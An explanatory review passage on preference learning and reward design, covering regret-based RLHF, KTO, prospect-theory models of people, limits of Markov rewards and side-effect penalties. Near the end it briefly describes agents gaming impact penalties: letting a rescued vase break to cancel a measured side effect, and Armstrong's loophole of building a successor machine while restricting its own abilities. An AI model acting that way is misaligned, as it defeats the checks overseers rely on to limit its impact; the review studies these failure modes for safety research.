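Cho and colleagues used the same robot-arm tasks with four kinds of dataset, some of which mixed segments from better and worse policies. Their method beat contrastive preference learning in 22 of 24 comparisons, with the largest improvement in picking objects from a bin. It beat the method that learns a reward function in only 14 of 24, but used about 6% as many parameters. The labels again came from a program that estimated regret, so these results concern how to learn from regret judgements, not whether people make them.

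### Complete chatbot answers

Knox and colleagues point out that the two models make identical predictions when actions have predictable results and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The first state then has the same value for both segments, and the last state has a value of zero because no reward remains. The segments' regrets therefore differ by exactly as much as their returns.

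Comparisons between complete chatbot answers usually fit this description. Both answers start from the same prompt, writing a word predictably adds it to the text, and the developer treats the end of the answer as the end of the task. Researchers could not tell from any number of such comparisons whether annotators were judging reward or regret, and assuming one rather than the other would not change what the chatbot learns. Consistent with this, Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation is a special case of their method, with one-step segments that share a starting state.

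The models can differ when an answer is only part of a longer task. A chatbot's clarifying question gives the user little at first, but it may be the best possible move. If its benefit comes only in later turns, the partial-return model gives it a low score, while the regret model gives it full credit. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that in 2024 Knox and colleagues derived the main method for training language models from either assumption. The derivation from partial return required setting the discount factor to zero, which ignores later turns. The derivation from regret did not, because an advantage already takes later turns into account.

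Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, applied the policy-labelled approach to chatbots. They argue that people judge a piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what else the writer could have done. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), gives each step of an answer the score

α · [log(π(step) / π_ref(step)) − D].

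Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The first term is the one used in direct preference optimisation. D measures how far the model that wrote the answer is expected to depart from π in later steps. Kim and colleagues estimate D from the rest of the answer, by averaging how much more likely each later step was under the model that wrote it than under π. If they don't know the writing model's probabilities, they treat the written answer as the only one it could have produced.

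The RePO experiments used two small Qwen models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 16,000 pairs of answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where another AI model judges the answers, the smaller model had a win rate of 36.6% with RePO and 23.9% with direct preference optimisation, after adjusting for answer length. For the larger model, the figures were 55.1% and 32.9%. But KTO, a method based on prospect theory, beat RePO at both sizes on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

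For mathematics, Kim and colleagues used 69,000 pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the smaller model scored 80.5% with RePO and 77.3% with direct preference optimisation. The size of some other gains is uncertain. On the harder MATH benchmark, the larger model scored 65.5% with RePO, but the paper gives its score with direct preference optimisation as 56.7% in one place and 63.7% in another. For the larger model, KTO beat the standard version of RePO on all five mathematics tests.

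Kim and colleagues also cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (words or parts of words) from correct solutions and added comparisons in which the complete version was preferred. Adding 30,000 of these pairs raised the smaller model's GSM8K score from 72.6% to 77.7% with direct preference optimisation, but left it at about 80% with RePO. The researchers conclude that RePO favours complete solutions even without these examples.

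None of the training pairs came from human judgements, so the results do not test the claim about how people think. RePO's advantage has to come from the term it adds for how the answer's author was likely to continue, because Knox and colleagues' regret model makes the same predictions as partial return for complete answers. That term could be a useful training signal even if annotators never think about regret.

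### Training annotators to fit the model

Developers can also try to make people's choices fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, all participants first learned the delivery game and its rewards. In one experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return while choosing, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Each of the first two groups made choices that fitted the corresponding model better than the control group's did and generally led to better reward functions. Real developers cannot display these numbers, because they do not know the reward function they are trying to learn.

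The researchers therefore tried teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people in each group. Both groups' choices moved towards the model they had learned. However, choices from people trained on partial return led to worse reward functions than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems described above, which make choices based on partial return less informative.

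Another experiment trained people in either partial return or regret in the delivery game, then asked them to compare segments in a new game with a spaceship. Only the training in partial return carried over. People in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them. Yet the untrained group's choices fitted the regret model better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model. People may find it easier to judge roughly how good a decision was than to calculate its regret.

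When the researchers changed only the question, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the original game. The researchers then added tunnels with random exits, so that a good decision could end badly. This let them separate regret from the change in the vehicle's prospects, which they could not do in the original delivery experiment. But neither question they tried moved choices significantly towards its intended model, and a question meant to focus people on the vehicle's prospects moved their choices towards regret instead.

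### Can annotators recognise optimal behaviour?

The regret model assumes that people can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour, at least roughly. Knox and colleagues accept that this assumption is weaker when annotators know less about a task. They designed their game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move was often hard to find, and the regret model still fitted better. However, their participants had learned the rules and rewards and had driven the vehicle themselves. Someone comparing two pieces of unfamiliar code may not have a similar sense of what the best programmer would have done.

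Mistakes of this kind affect the two approaches differently. Suppose a novice chess player prefers a move that captures a queen but allows checkmate three moves later. If she is judging only the immediate gain, a learner that uses partial return can infer that captures are valuable and that losing is very bad, then work out by planning ahead that this capture is a mistake. A learner that uses regret treats her preference as a judgement about the whole future of the game, so it takes her error as evidence that the move is good. Hejna and colleagues prove that their regret-based method always learns a policy that is optimal for some reward function, so this optimality is not evidence that the annotators were right.

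Annotators may also disagree about what will happen next. Kim and colleagues observe that whether someone prefers an unfinished piece of reasoning to the alternative may depend on whether they expect it to continue well or go wrong. In 2024 Marklund and Van Roy proposed a model that does not assume that people know how the environment works, or that they value each state as if the system will act optimally from there. Their model is more realistic for difficult tasks, but the learner then has to separate what annotators want from what they expect the system to do.

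## Learning from people who weigh gains and losses

In some versions of prospect theory, expectations set the reference point, so they can shape people's preferences as well as their predictions. Some AI researchers have used the theory's value function to design training objectives for language models. Others have used the theory to model people who make risky choices, so that a robot can predict those choices or infer what the people want. Inferring someone's goals this way depends on the theory being right about that person, whereas a training objective can work well even if the theory is wrong about annotators.

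### How Kahneman–Tversky Optimization works

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model on single answers marked good or bad. These labels are cheaper to collect than the comparisons that direct preference optimisation requires.

The method first gives each answer y to a prompt x an implied reward, using the same ratio of probabilities as direct preference optimisation:

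r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

If the model in training, π, is four times as likely to give an answer as the starting model, π_ref, the implied reward is log 4, or about 1.39.

The method then compares this reward with a reference point, z₀, which is the average implied reward of the answers the model now tends to give. Sampling new answers to calculate z₀ would be slow, so the researchers estimate it from each small batch of data. They pair each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero.

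The value of the answer is

v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is good, and v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is bad,

where σ is the logistic function. Training tries to make these values as high as possible. The logistic curve is S-shaped, like prospect theory's value function, but it avoids the numerical problems that the original function causes in training. The number β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad answers count.

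For example, let β and both weights be 1. If z₀ is 0.5, an answer with an implied reward of 1.39 has a value of 0.71 if it is good and 0.29 if it is bad. If z₀ rises to 1.39, the value is 0.5 in both cases. A change to the model that raises z₀ as much as the reward of a good answer therefore doesn't increase that answer's value. To increase it, the model has to make good answers more likely without drifting as far from its starting point in general.

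### Results and ablations

To compare KTO with direct preference optimisation on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into a good answer and a bad one. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO did better on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters when neither method followed an earlier round of fine-tuning. The difference was statistically significant for the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models. On the Pythia family of models, the two methods did not differ significantly. KTO still did better on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers and gave the rest more weight.

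In a further test, human judges compared each trained model's answers with reference answers in 214 conversations. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the reference 72.9% of the time, and the other model's 62.1% of the time. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for one trained with direct preference optimisation.

The researchers then changed parts of the method. Fixing z₀ at zero lowered the GSM8K score to 49.5% and the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 49.0%. Replacing the S-shaped curve with one that bends the same way throughout, as in direct preference optimisation, lowered the scores more, to 42.5% on GSM8K and 43.2% on BBH. Replacing it with a straight line lowered the BBH score to 6.1%.

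In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on images that people had liked or disliked. They compared three shapes of curve, and the S-shape again worked best. They kept the idea of a reference point but thought it unclear whether prospect theory's other assumptions about people applied.

### Why the results do not show that annotators are loss-averse

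KTO computes its reference point, z₀, from the model's output probabilities, so z₀ changes during training, even though the annotators gave their labels beforehand. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend their rough estimate of z₀ by suggesting that people's reference points are also biased, because people give too much weight to answers they have recently judged. This is plausible, but they did not measure what any annotator expected. They also accept that people almost certainly do not value text the way prospect theory says they value monetary gambles.

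The recommended weights do not reflect loss aversion. By default, good and bad answers count equally. After adjusting for how many there are of each, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones. When they gave bad answers twice the weight, the BBH score fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They suggest that giving bad answers more weight may be better for tasks such as avoiding toxic language, so the right weights seem to depend on what the developer wants from the model.

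These weights also differ from λ in prospect theory because they depend on an answer's label rather than on which side of the reference point its implied reward falls. An answer labeled good keeps the weight for good answers even if its implied reward is below z₀.

A simpler explanation for why the S-shape helps is that the curve is nearly flat far from z₀, so answers with extreme implied rewards have little effect on training. Annotators mislabelled some of these answers, and ignoring them keeps the model from learning the mistakes. But the model may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

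Another possible explanation requires good and bad labels to count equally. Suppose a prompt has only two answers, and 60% of people prefer A while 40% prefer B. If the starting model strongly favours B, direct preference optimisation can leave B more likely than A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update makes A more likely relative to B if the labels have equal weight. It follows from their formula that this guarantee fails if bad labels count 2.25 times as much as good ones, the ratio Tversky and Kahneman estimated for loss aversion. With that weighting, the first update moves the model further towards B if it starts out more than about 3.2 times as likely to give B as A.

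Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that older training objectives work partly because they reflect human biases. They define a family of "human-aware losses", which includes direct preference optimisation and PPO-Clip, a standard objective for reinforcement learning. But the definition requires only a reference point and a value that never falls as the implied reward rises. It does not require loss aversion or an S-shaped curve, so an objective can belong to the family without matching human psychology. In direct preference optimisation, the reference point is the reward of the rejected answer. For PPO-Clip, the proof constructs a distribution of answers that makes the reference point zero.

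Comparisons alone could not locate an annotator's reference point, even if she had one. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions, but it can turn every answer from a loss into a gain if the reference point stays fixed. A direct test for a reference point would have to change what annotators expect, for example by showing some of them excellent answers and others poor ones before they all rate the same answer.

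### Humanline and perceived probabilities

KTO leaves out prospect theory's decision weights because people do not see the full range of answers that a model could give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore these weights in *Humanline*. Training usually works better on fresh answers from the current model than on stored answers from other models. They attribute this to fresh answers being closer to what people perceive the model as likely to produce.

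Liu and colleagues also claim that PPO and GRPO, two common training objectives, already include part of this distorted perception. Both use clipping, which limits how much a change in a token's probability can affect training. They prove that clipping is a limiting case of a sampling procedure based on prospect theory's weighting function.

The Humanline method makes two changes to an existing objective. At regular intervals, it replaces the reference model with the trained model from one step earlier. It also clips the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the objective.

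The researchers tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained to follow instructions. With the ordinary objectives, fresh answers produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as stored answers. With Humanline, stored answers did about as well as fresh ones, and training with GRPO was more than six times as fast. In mathematics, a smaller model still got 59.3% of test problems right, the same as with ordinary training, when it generated new answers 64 times less often. The method did not make up for poor data, and stored answers to which the starting model assigned very low probability gave worse results.

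These savings are useful, but they are weak evidence about how people perceive probabilities. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of text as they do those of monetary prizes, and consider this intractable to measure directly. Updating the reference model, which does not involve distorted probabilities, produced most of the improvement, although closing the gap completely also required clipping.

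Clipping also matches human perception only loosely. In the sampling procedure, the threshold for ignoring a token is partly random. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 0.61 for the weighting function, the random part has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Ordinary clipping has fixed thresholds, so the procedure matches it only when this variation is zero, which requires moving away from the values that describe people. The researchers chose their own limits based on what worked best in training.

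### Robots that model people's attitudes to risk

The second use of prospect theory is to model people's behaviour. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compared it with the usual assumption in robotics that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are most likely to choose the action with the highest expected reward but sometimes make mistakes.

In one study, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 fine, while stopping would mean a fine for returning a rental car late. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was then better on average. A model based on prospect theory fitted these choices better than the noisily rational model. When the chance was 95%, stopping was better on average and the two models fitted the choices equally well.

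In another study, 50 people worked with a robot to stack cups and chose which of two towers to build. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most people chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model could not predict this, because it always gives the option with the higher average at least a 50% chance of being chosen.

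The result supports modelling attitudes to risk, but not prospect theory in particular. Any utility function that flattens quickly enough would also rank the stable tower higher. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, prospect theory predicts the opposite choice, because the unstable tower has a value of 0.261 × 105^0.88, or about 15.7, and the stable one 20^0.88, or about 14.0. The prospect-theory model succeeded because the researchers fitted its parameters to the choices and then measured how well it reproduced those same choices. It has six parameters, whereas the noisily rational model has only one.

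A laboratory test with ten people was more demanding because the robot had to act on its predictions. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the prospect-theory model, it got in their way less often and they finished sooner. But the robot had been given the points and the chance of collapse, so it had to predict what people would do without having to learn what they wanted.

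Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied the harder problem of learning the reward itself. They used a simulated robot that moved among pedestrians and had seven possible actions. They simulated each action 50 times and recorded five features, such as progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. A simulated teacher then compared pairs of actions, and a learner used the comparisons to estimate how much each feature mattered.

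One teacher followed expected utility, and two followed prospect theory with different strengths of loss aversion and probability weighting. One learner assumed expected utility, and the other estimated prospect theory's parameters along with the reward. Each learner did best with the teacher that matched its assumptions. For the expected-utility teacher, the extra parameters only made learning less efficient. For the other two teachers, the expected-utility learner's choices remained worse even with more data, because it could fit a strong reaction to rare collisions only by distorting the values it assigned to the features.

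Tung and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and no people took part. They also did not compare teachers with different reference points. Their score measured how far the robot's choice fell short of the teacher's in value. A robot that copies the teacher's choices always does well on this score, whether or not the teacher would want it to copy her aversion to losses.

### The same amounts from different reference points

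An unknown reference point creates a separate problem. Suppose a person has £200 and counts gains at face value and losses double. She can keep the £200 or take a bet with an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100. If her reference point is £200, the bet is worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 200 = −25, so she refuses it.

We can offer her the same final amounts in a different way. She starts with £100 and chooses between a sure gain of £100 and an even chance of gaining £250 or nothing. The sure option still leaves her with £200, and the gamble with £350 or £100. But if she now measures gains and losses from £100, the gamble is worth 125 and the sure option 100, so she gambles.

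| Reference point | Value of ending with £200 | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 100 | 125 | Gamble |
| £150 | 50 | 50 | Either |
| £200 | 0 | −25 | £200 |
| £300 | −200 | −175 | Gamble |

No utility function over final amounts can fit both of her choices. Refusing the first bet requires

u(£200) > ½u(£350) + ½u(£100),

and accepting the second gamble requires the opposite. If she makes both choices equally reliably and a learner sees equal numbers of each, a Bradley–Terry model that scores only the final amounts will predict 50% for both, as it does for a balanced cycle of preferences.

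A learner that allows for loss aversion can still go wrong if it assumes the wrong reference point. If her reference point is s pounds below what she has, with s less than 100, she takes the bet when

λ < (150 − s) / (100 − s).

This limit is 1.5 when s is 0, 2 when s is 50 and 3.5 when s is 80. If we see her accept the bet and wrongly assume that s is 0, we will conclude that λ is below 1.5. But λ could be any size if her reference point is low enough.

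### Goals and biases that produce the same choices

Even if we know the reference point, we cannot infer her reason from the refusal alone. She may weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. She may have no loss aversion but a utility equal to the logarithm of her money, which makes £200 better than an even chance of £350 or £100. She may give the chance of winning a weight below 0.4. Or she may dislike gambling itself, in which case refusing is what she wants and not a bias in how she pursues money.

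*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It models a person as a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goals.

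For example, the woman with £200 could want money but have a planner that exaggerates losses. She could also be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, or have no goals and a planner that produces this behaviour anyway. Or she could want the opposite of what we first thought and have a planner that acts on the reverse of what she wants. These descriptions predict the same choices in every situation, so observing her for longer cannot show which is right.

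We cannot identify her goals by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the descriptions in which she has no goals, or wants to do exactly what she does, are among the simplest. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds very little length, so simplicity cannot determine even whether she wants to gain money or lose it.

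The result depends on a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible description is very short. The claim that sensible descriptions are more complex than the absurd ones is also a conjecture. One argument for it is that people judge rationality differently. Paul Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A description of someone's biases therefore includes a view about rationality that we cannot infer from her behaviour.

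Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable way of pursuing one. The identifiability proofs for regret-based feedback also rely on such an assumption, namely that the learner already knows how annotators turn rewards into preferences.

### How much a wrong assumption matters

Whether an approximate model of people is good enough depends on the kind of error. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a very small bias in behaviour, if deliberately constructed, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identify reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so that a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error.

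*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which some kinds of irrational behaviour made rewards easier to infer than rational behaviour did, provided the learner knew about the bias. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference much more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she saw both will infer that she values the nearby reward almost as much as the larger one, or more.

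A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has run out of her favourite crisps. If a robot assumes that the crisps were on the shelf, it will infer that she prefers peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true reward, of the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot updates towards the opposite reward. Such errors could do further damage if her reference point is the most she can guarantee herself, because that also depends on her options.

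### Data that would narrow the possibilities

An experimenter can distinguish some of these explanations by asking more questions. One test for loss aversion is to offer the same final amounts from a lower reference point. The woman who counts losses double now takes the gamble. Someone with logarithmic utility still refuses it, because the final amounts are the same. Someone who gives the chance of winning a weight of 0.35 also refuses, because 0.35 × 250 is less than 100.

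The experimenter can separate the last two by offering the original bet to people who have £400. The person with logarithmic utility now accepts it, while the one who underweights the chance of winning still refuses. Varying the odds would show whether her weights change with the probability, and choices without risk could help measure how much she values each outcome.

These tests assume that people adopt the intended reference point. If the loss-averse woman keeps thinking of £200 as hers, she will refuse both times, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that she isn't loss-averse. It would help to ask people what they expected before they chose, and to change their expectations early enough for them to adjust.

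Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win and have judged from his confident play that his hand is even better. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. If Alice were a computer program, we could look at its code, although we would still need to know what its variables represented. With a human, we would have to interpret what is happening in her brain.

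A learner could also show the woman with £200 both descriptions of the gamble together, explain that the final amounts are the same, and ask which of her choices she wants to keep. If she keeps only the gamble, the learner could treat her refusal as a mistake. If she keeps both choices, it could treat gains and losses as part of what she cares about. Both inferences rely on the normative assumption that her considered answer is a better guide to her goals than her original choices.

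## AI objectives that depend on what could have happened

Whether developers write an AI system's objective by hand or learn it from people, they usually express it as a Markov reward. The system receives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, where a state is again the system's situation at a given moment. The number doesn't depend on what happened earlier or on what else could have happened. The system tries to maximise the expected total

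E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising a total of this kind. Preferences based on regret, disappointment or fair chances are difficult cases for this hypothesis.

### What one reward can rank

Suppose a system has four policies, each of which enters it in one of the four Allais lotteries, and its reward depends only on the prize. A policy's expected reward is then the probability-weighted average of the rewards for its prizes, so the reward acts as a utility function. By the same contradiction as before, no choice of rewards can rank both L2 above L1 and L3 above L4. The developer could add bonuses for choosing L2 and L3, which would produce that ranking but wouldn't help with a fifth lottery with different odds.

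In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent a system's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which include transitivity and independence. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns delay. Suppose there is no discounting, a coin toss decides which of two experiences the system gets, and one of the two would come after a short wait. The axiom requires the system not to care which one is delayed, because the wait is equally likely either way.

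The cyclic preferences that regret theory allows violate transitivity, and disappointment violates independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that using a Markov reward forces a goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not this is appropriate. Letting the reward depend on the whole history removes the need for the fifth axiom but not for independence. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes independence as the irrelevance of unrealised alternatives and notes that people often consider counterfactual outcomes when they judge a sequence of events, so their preferences between sequences may violate independence.

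Some simple tasks are also impossible to express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, where a policy is acceptable if it takes each action in exactly one state. If the actions don't affect where the system goes next, a policy's total reward is one amount for its action in the first state plus another for its action in the second. The two acceptable policies' totals therefore have the same sum as the two unacceptable policies' totals, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. When Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in small environments, they found inexpressible ones under nearly all the conditions they tried.

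### Caution and fairness

A person might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one with an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. Expected utility theory can represent this preference with a utility function that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked whether a developer could get the same effect by replacing the original reward with a different Markov reward.

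Let G₁ and G₂ be the total rewards under two Markov reward functions with the same discount factor, which must be at least 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two totals put all sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

G₁ = b · G₂ + a

for some constant a and some positive b. Such a change is called affine. It only rescales and shifts the total, so it doesn't make the system more cautious. This rules out the logarithmic, power, exponential and quadratic functions that economists commonly use to model risk aversion.

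Suppose a system collects coins, and its utility is the square root of the number it has. Ignoring discounting, the first coin adds 1 to its utility and the hundredth adds about 0.05. If the state does not record how many coins the system already has, a Markov reward must be the same for both coins.

The theorem covers all sequences, including ones that can't occur in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate accept that a new reward can sometimes reproduce the flattened total if the environment branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state. But the developer would need to know that environment in detail, and the reward would not have the same effect in a different one.

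Someone with a square-root utility for the total still satisfies independence, so her preferences differ from Allais's. They fail the condition on how rewards combine over time, but a system can handle them by keeping track of what it has earned. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds this running total, called stock, to the state. The system can then accept a gamble when it has earned a lot and refuse the same gamble when it has earned little. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could achieve various specific scores on request. Stock alone is not enough to model disappointment, because a system that has won nothing has the same stock after L1 as after L3, although disappointment should be greater after L1.

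Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for systems with several rewards. A single Markov reward can reproduce an objective's ranking of policies only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. In the kidney case, suppose the system gets a reward of 1 if Ann gets the kidney and a separate reward of 1 if Bob does, and it ranks policies by the lower of the two expected totals. Each direct award scores 0 and the coin toss scores ½, so the system tosses the coin. Under any weighted sum, as under expected utility, the toss could not score higher than both direct awards. A developer can therefore give an AI system a preference for fair chances, but not by using a single reward for who gets the kidney.

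### More expressive objectives

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence in a language, where the sentence's meaning is a preference between policies. Some languages can express more preferences than others. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 such languages and argue that none is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques.

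Some of the 17 can represent disappointment because they score the whole distribution of a policy's results. One of these gets its flexibility from a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, so a system with 100 states and four actions would need 40,000 rewards. None of the 17 can represent the cyclic preferences that regret theory allows, because each ranks all policies in a single order.

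Other researchers have studied preferences that violate particular axioms. For example, a system might refuse any added risk of a collision, however much time the risk would save. This violates continuity, another of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, describe when preferences of this kind need two rewards, with the first always taking priority. They show that the resulting optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary ones. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) shows that a problem can have an optimal policy even when no expected reward represents the preferences, so a goal that violates the axioms may still be possible to pursue.

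### Always being able to return

Some goals concern what a system could do. For example, Skalse and Abate consider the instruction to always be able to return to the start, which a system can obey without ever going back. To represent such goals, they define a modal reward, R◇(s, a, τ), which can depend on the transition function τ as well as on the state s and action a. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, so it determines what is possible. A modal reward might be 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for entering a state from which the system can't return to the start.

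Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. But no ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that its dependence on τ never makes a real difference to the ranking.

The first part holds because a developer who knows τ can find all the traps and give each one a reward of −1. To see why the second part holds, suppose a robot can drop onto a ledge in either of two buildings, and only the first building has a ladder back up. The modal reward penalises the drop only in the second building, but an ordinary reward must treat the drop the same way in both. If the ordinary reward includes the penalty, the robot avoids a harmless ledge in the first building, and if it doesn't, the robot may strand itself in the second.

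This creates a problem when a reward is learned in one environment and used in another. Suppose annotators compare robots only in the building with the ladder, and prefer behaviour that keeps a way back. A Markov reward can fit all their choices without penalising the ledge. If developers then use this reward to train a robot for the second building, the robot may strand itself, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed. Collecting more comparisons in the first building would not reveal the fault.

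Abel and colleagues had already proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. They also gave an efficient method for finding any shared reward for a known list of environments, which helps developers who know where they will use the system. Another option is to give the reward model a description of the environment, such as a map of the ladders. The model is then no longer an ordinary reward, and it would need examples from enough buildings to learn that ladders matter.

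Optimal-policy regret also depends on τ, but it is vacuous in Skalse and Abate's sense because minimising it amounts to maximising the underlying reward. A developer who uses regret judgements to recover the underlying reward can reuse it in a new environment. Contrastive preference learning produces only a policy, which is tied to the environment where annotators made their judgements.

### Side effects and the choice of baseline

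Skalse and Abate count work on side effects as an existing use of modal objectives. A robot that earns a reward only for fetching a parcel may knock over a vase on the way. Developers can't list everything it should leave alone, so some researchers subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

reward − β · d(current state, baseline state).

Here d measures the difference between the two states, and β sets how much weight that difference gets. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues studied how the choice of baseline affects behaviour, using small simulated worlds with a conveyor belt. In one, a person is about to eat sushi from the belt. In another, the robot earns a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise fall off the end and break.

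| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | The robot may stop the person from eating | It saves the vase |
| The world if the robot had never acted | It leaves the sushi alone | It may save the vase, then put it back on the belt |
| The world if the robot had skipped only its latest action | It leaves the sushi alone | It saves the vase |

If the baseline is the starting state, eaten sushi counts as a side effect even though the robot didn't cause it. An inaction baseline counts an unbroken vase as a side effect, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. The robot can then undo this side effect by letting the vase break after it collects its reward. The last baseline, called stepwise inaction, avoids both problems. Once the vase is off the belt, it would stay safe if the robot skipped an action, so the robot is penalized for putting it back.

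Stepwise inaction also removes the incentive to repair damage. Suppose a robot opens a front door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot may incur a penalty for opening the door. But once it is outside, leaving the door open is the same as doing nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to go back and close it. Inaction can also be a dangerous baseline, for example for a car on a motorway.

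How the difference from the baseline is measured also matters. Krakovna and colleagues' measure counts the states that have become harder to reach than from the baseline. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead compare how well the system could pursue other goals after acting and after doing nothing. In 2020 they tested this in SafeLife, a set of games in which an agent can easily destroy patterns unrelated to its task. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue one randomly generated goal was enough for it to avoid many side effects while still completing its task.

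These tests used simulations where doing nothing was possible and mostly harmless. Stuart Armstrong has also described a loophole in such penalties. A system could build a second machine to do its work and then restrict its own abilities, so that its measured power barely changes.

### Counterfactual harm

A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Jonathan Richens and colleagues built this distinction into an objective. They measure harm by how much worse off someone is than she would have been under a default action, such as no treatment:

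harm = max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome)).

The system then maximises expected utility minus w times expected harm, where w sets how much harm matters.

In one of their examples, half of patients recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction. The treatments have equal expected utility, but only Treatment 2 does harm. If the reaction is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated, half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would otherwise have lived. With w = 1 and a utility of 1 for recovery, Treatment 1 is worth 0.8 and Treatment 2 is worth 0.7.

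Like regret, harm compares what happened with what another action would have produced in the same circumstances. But the other action is always the default, so each option has a single score and preferences can't form cycles. The rule works like loss aversion with a coefficient of 1 + w, where the reference point is the outcome that patient would have had under the default.

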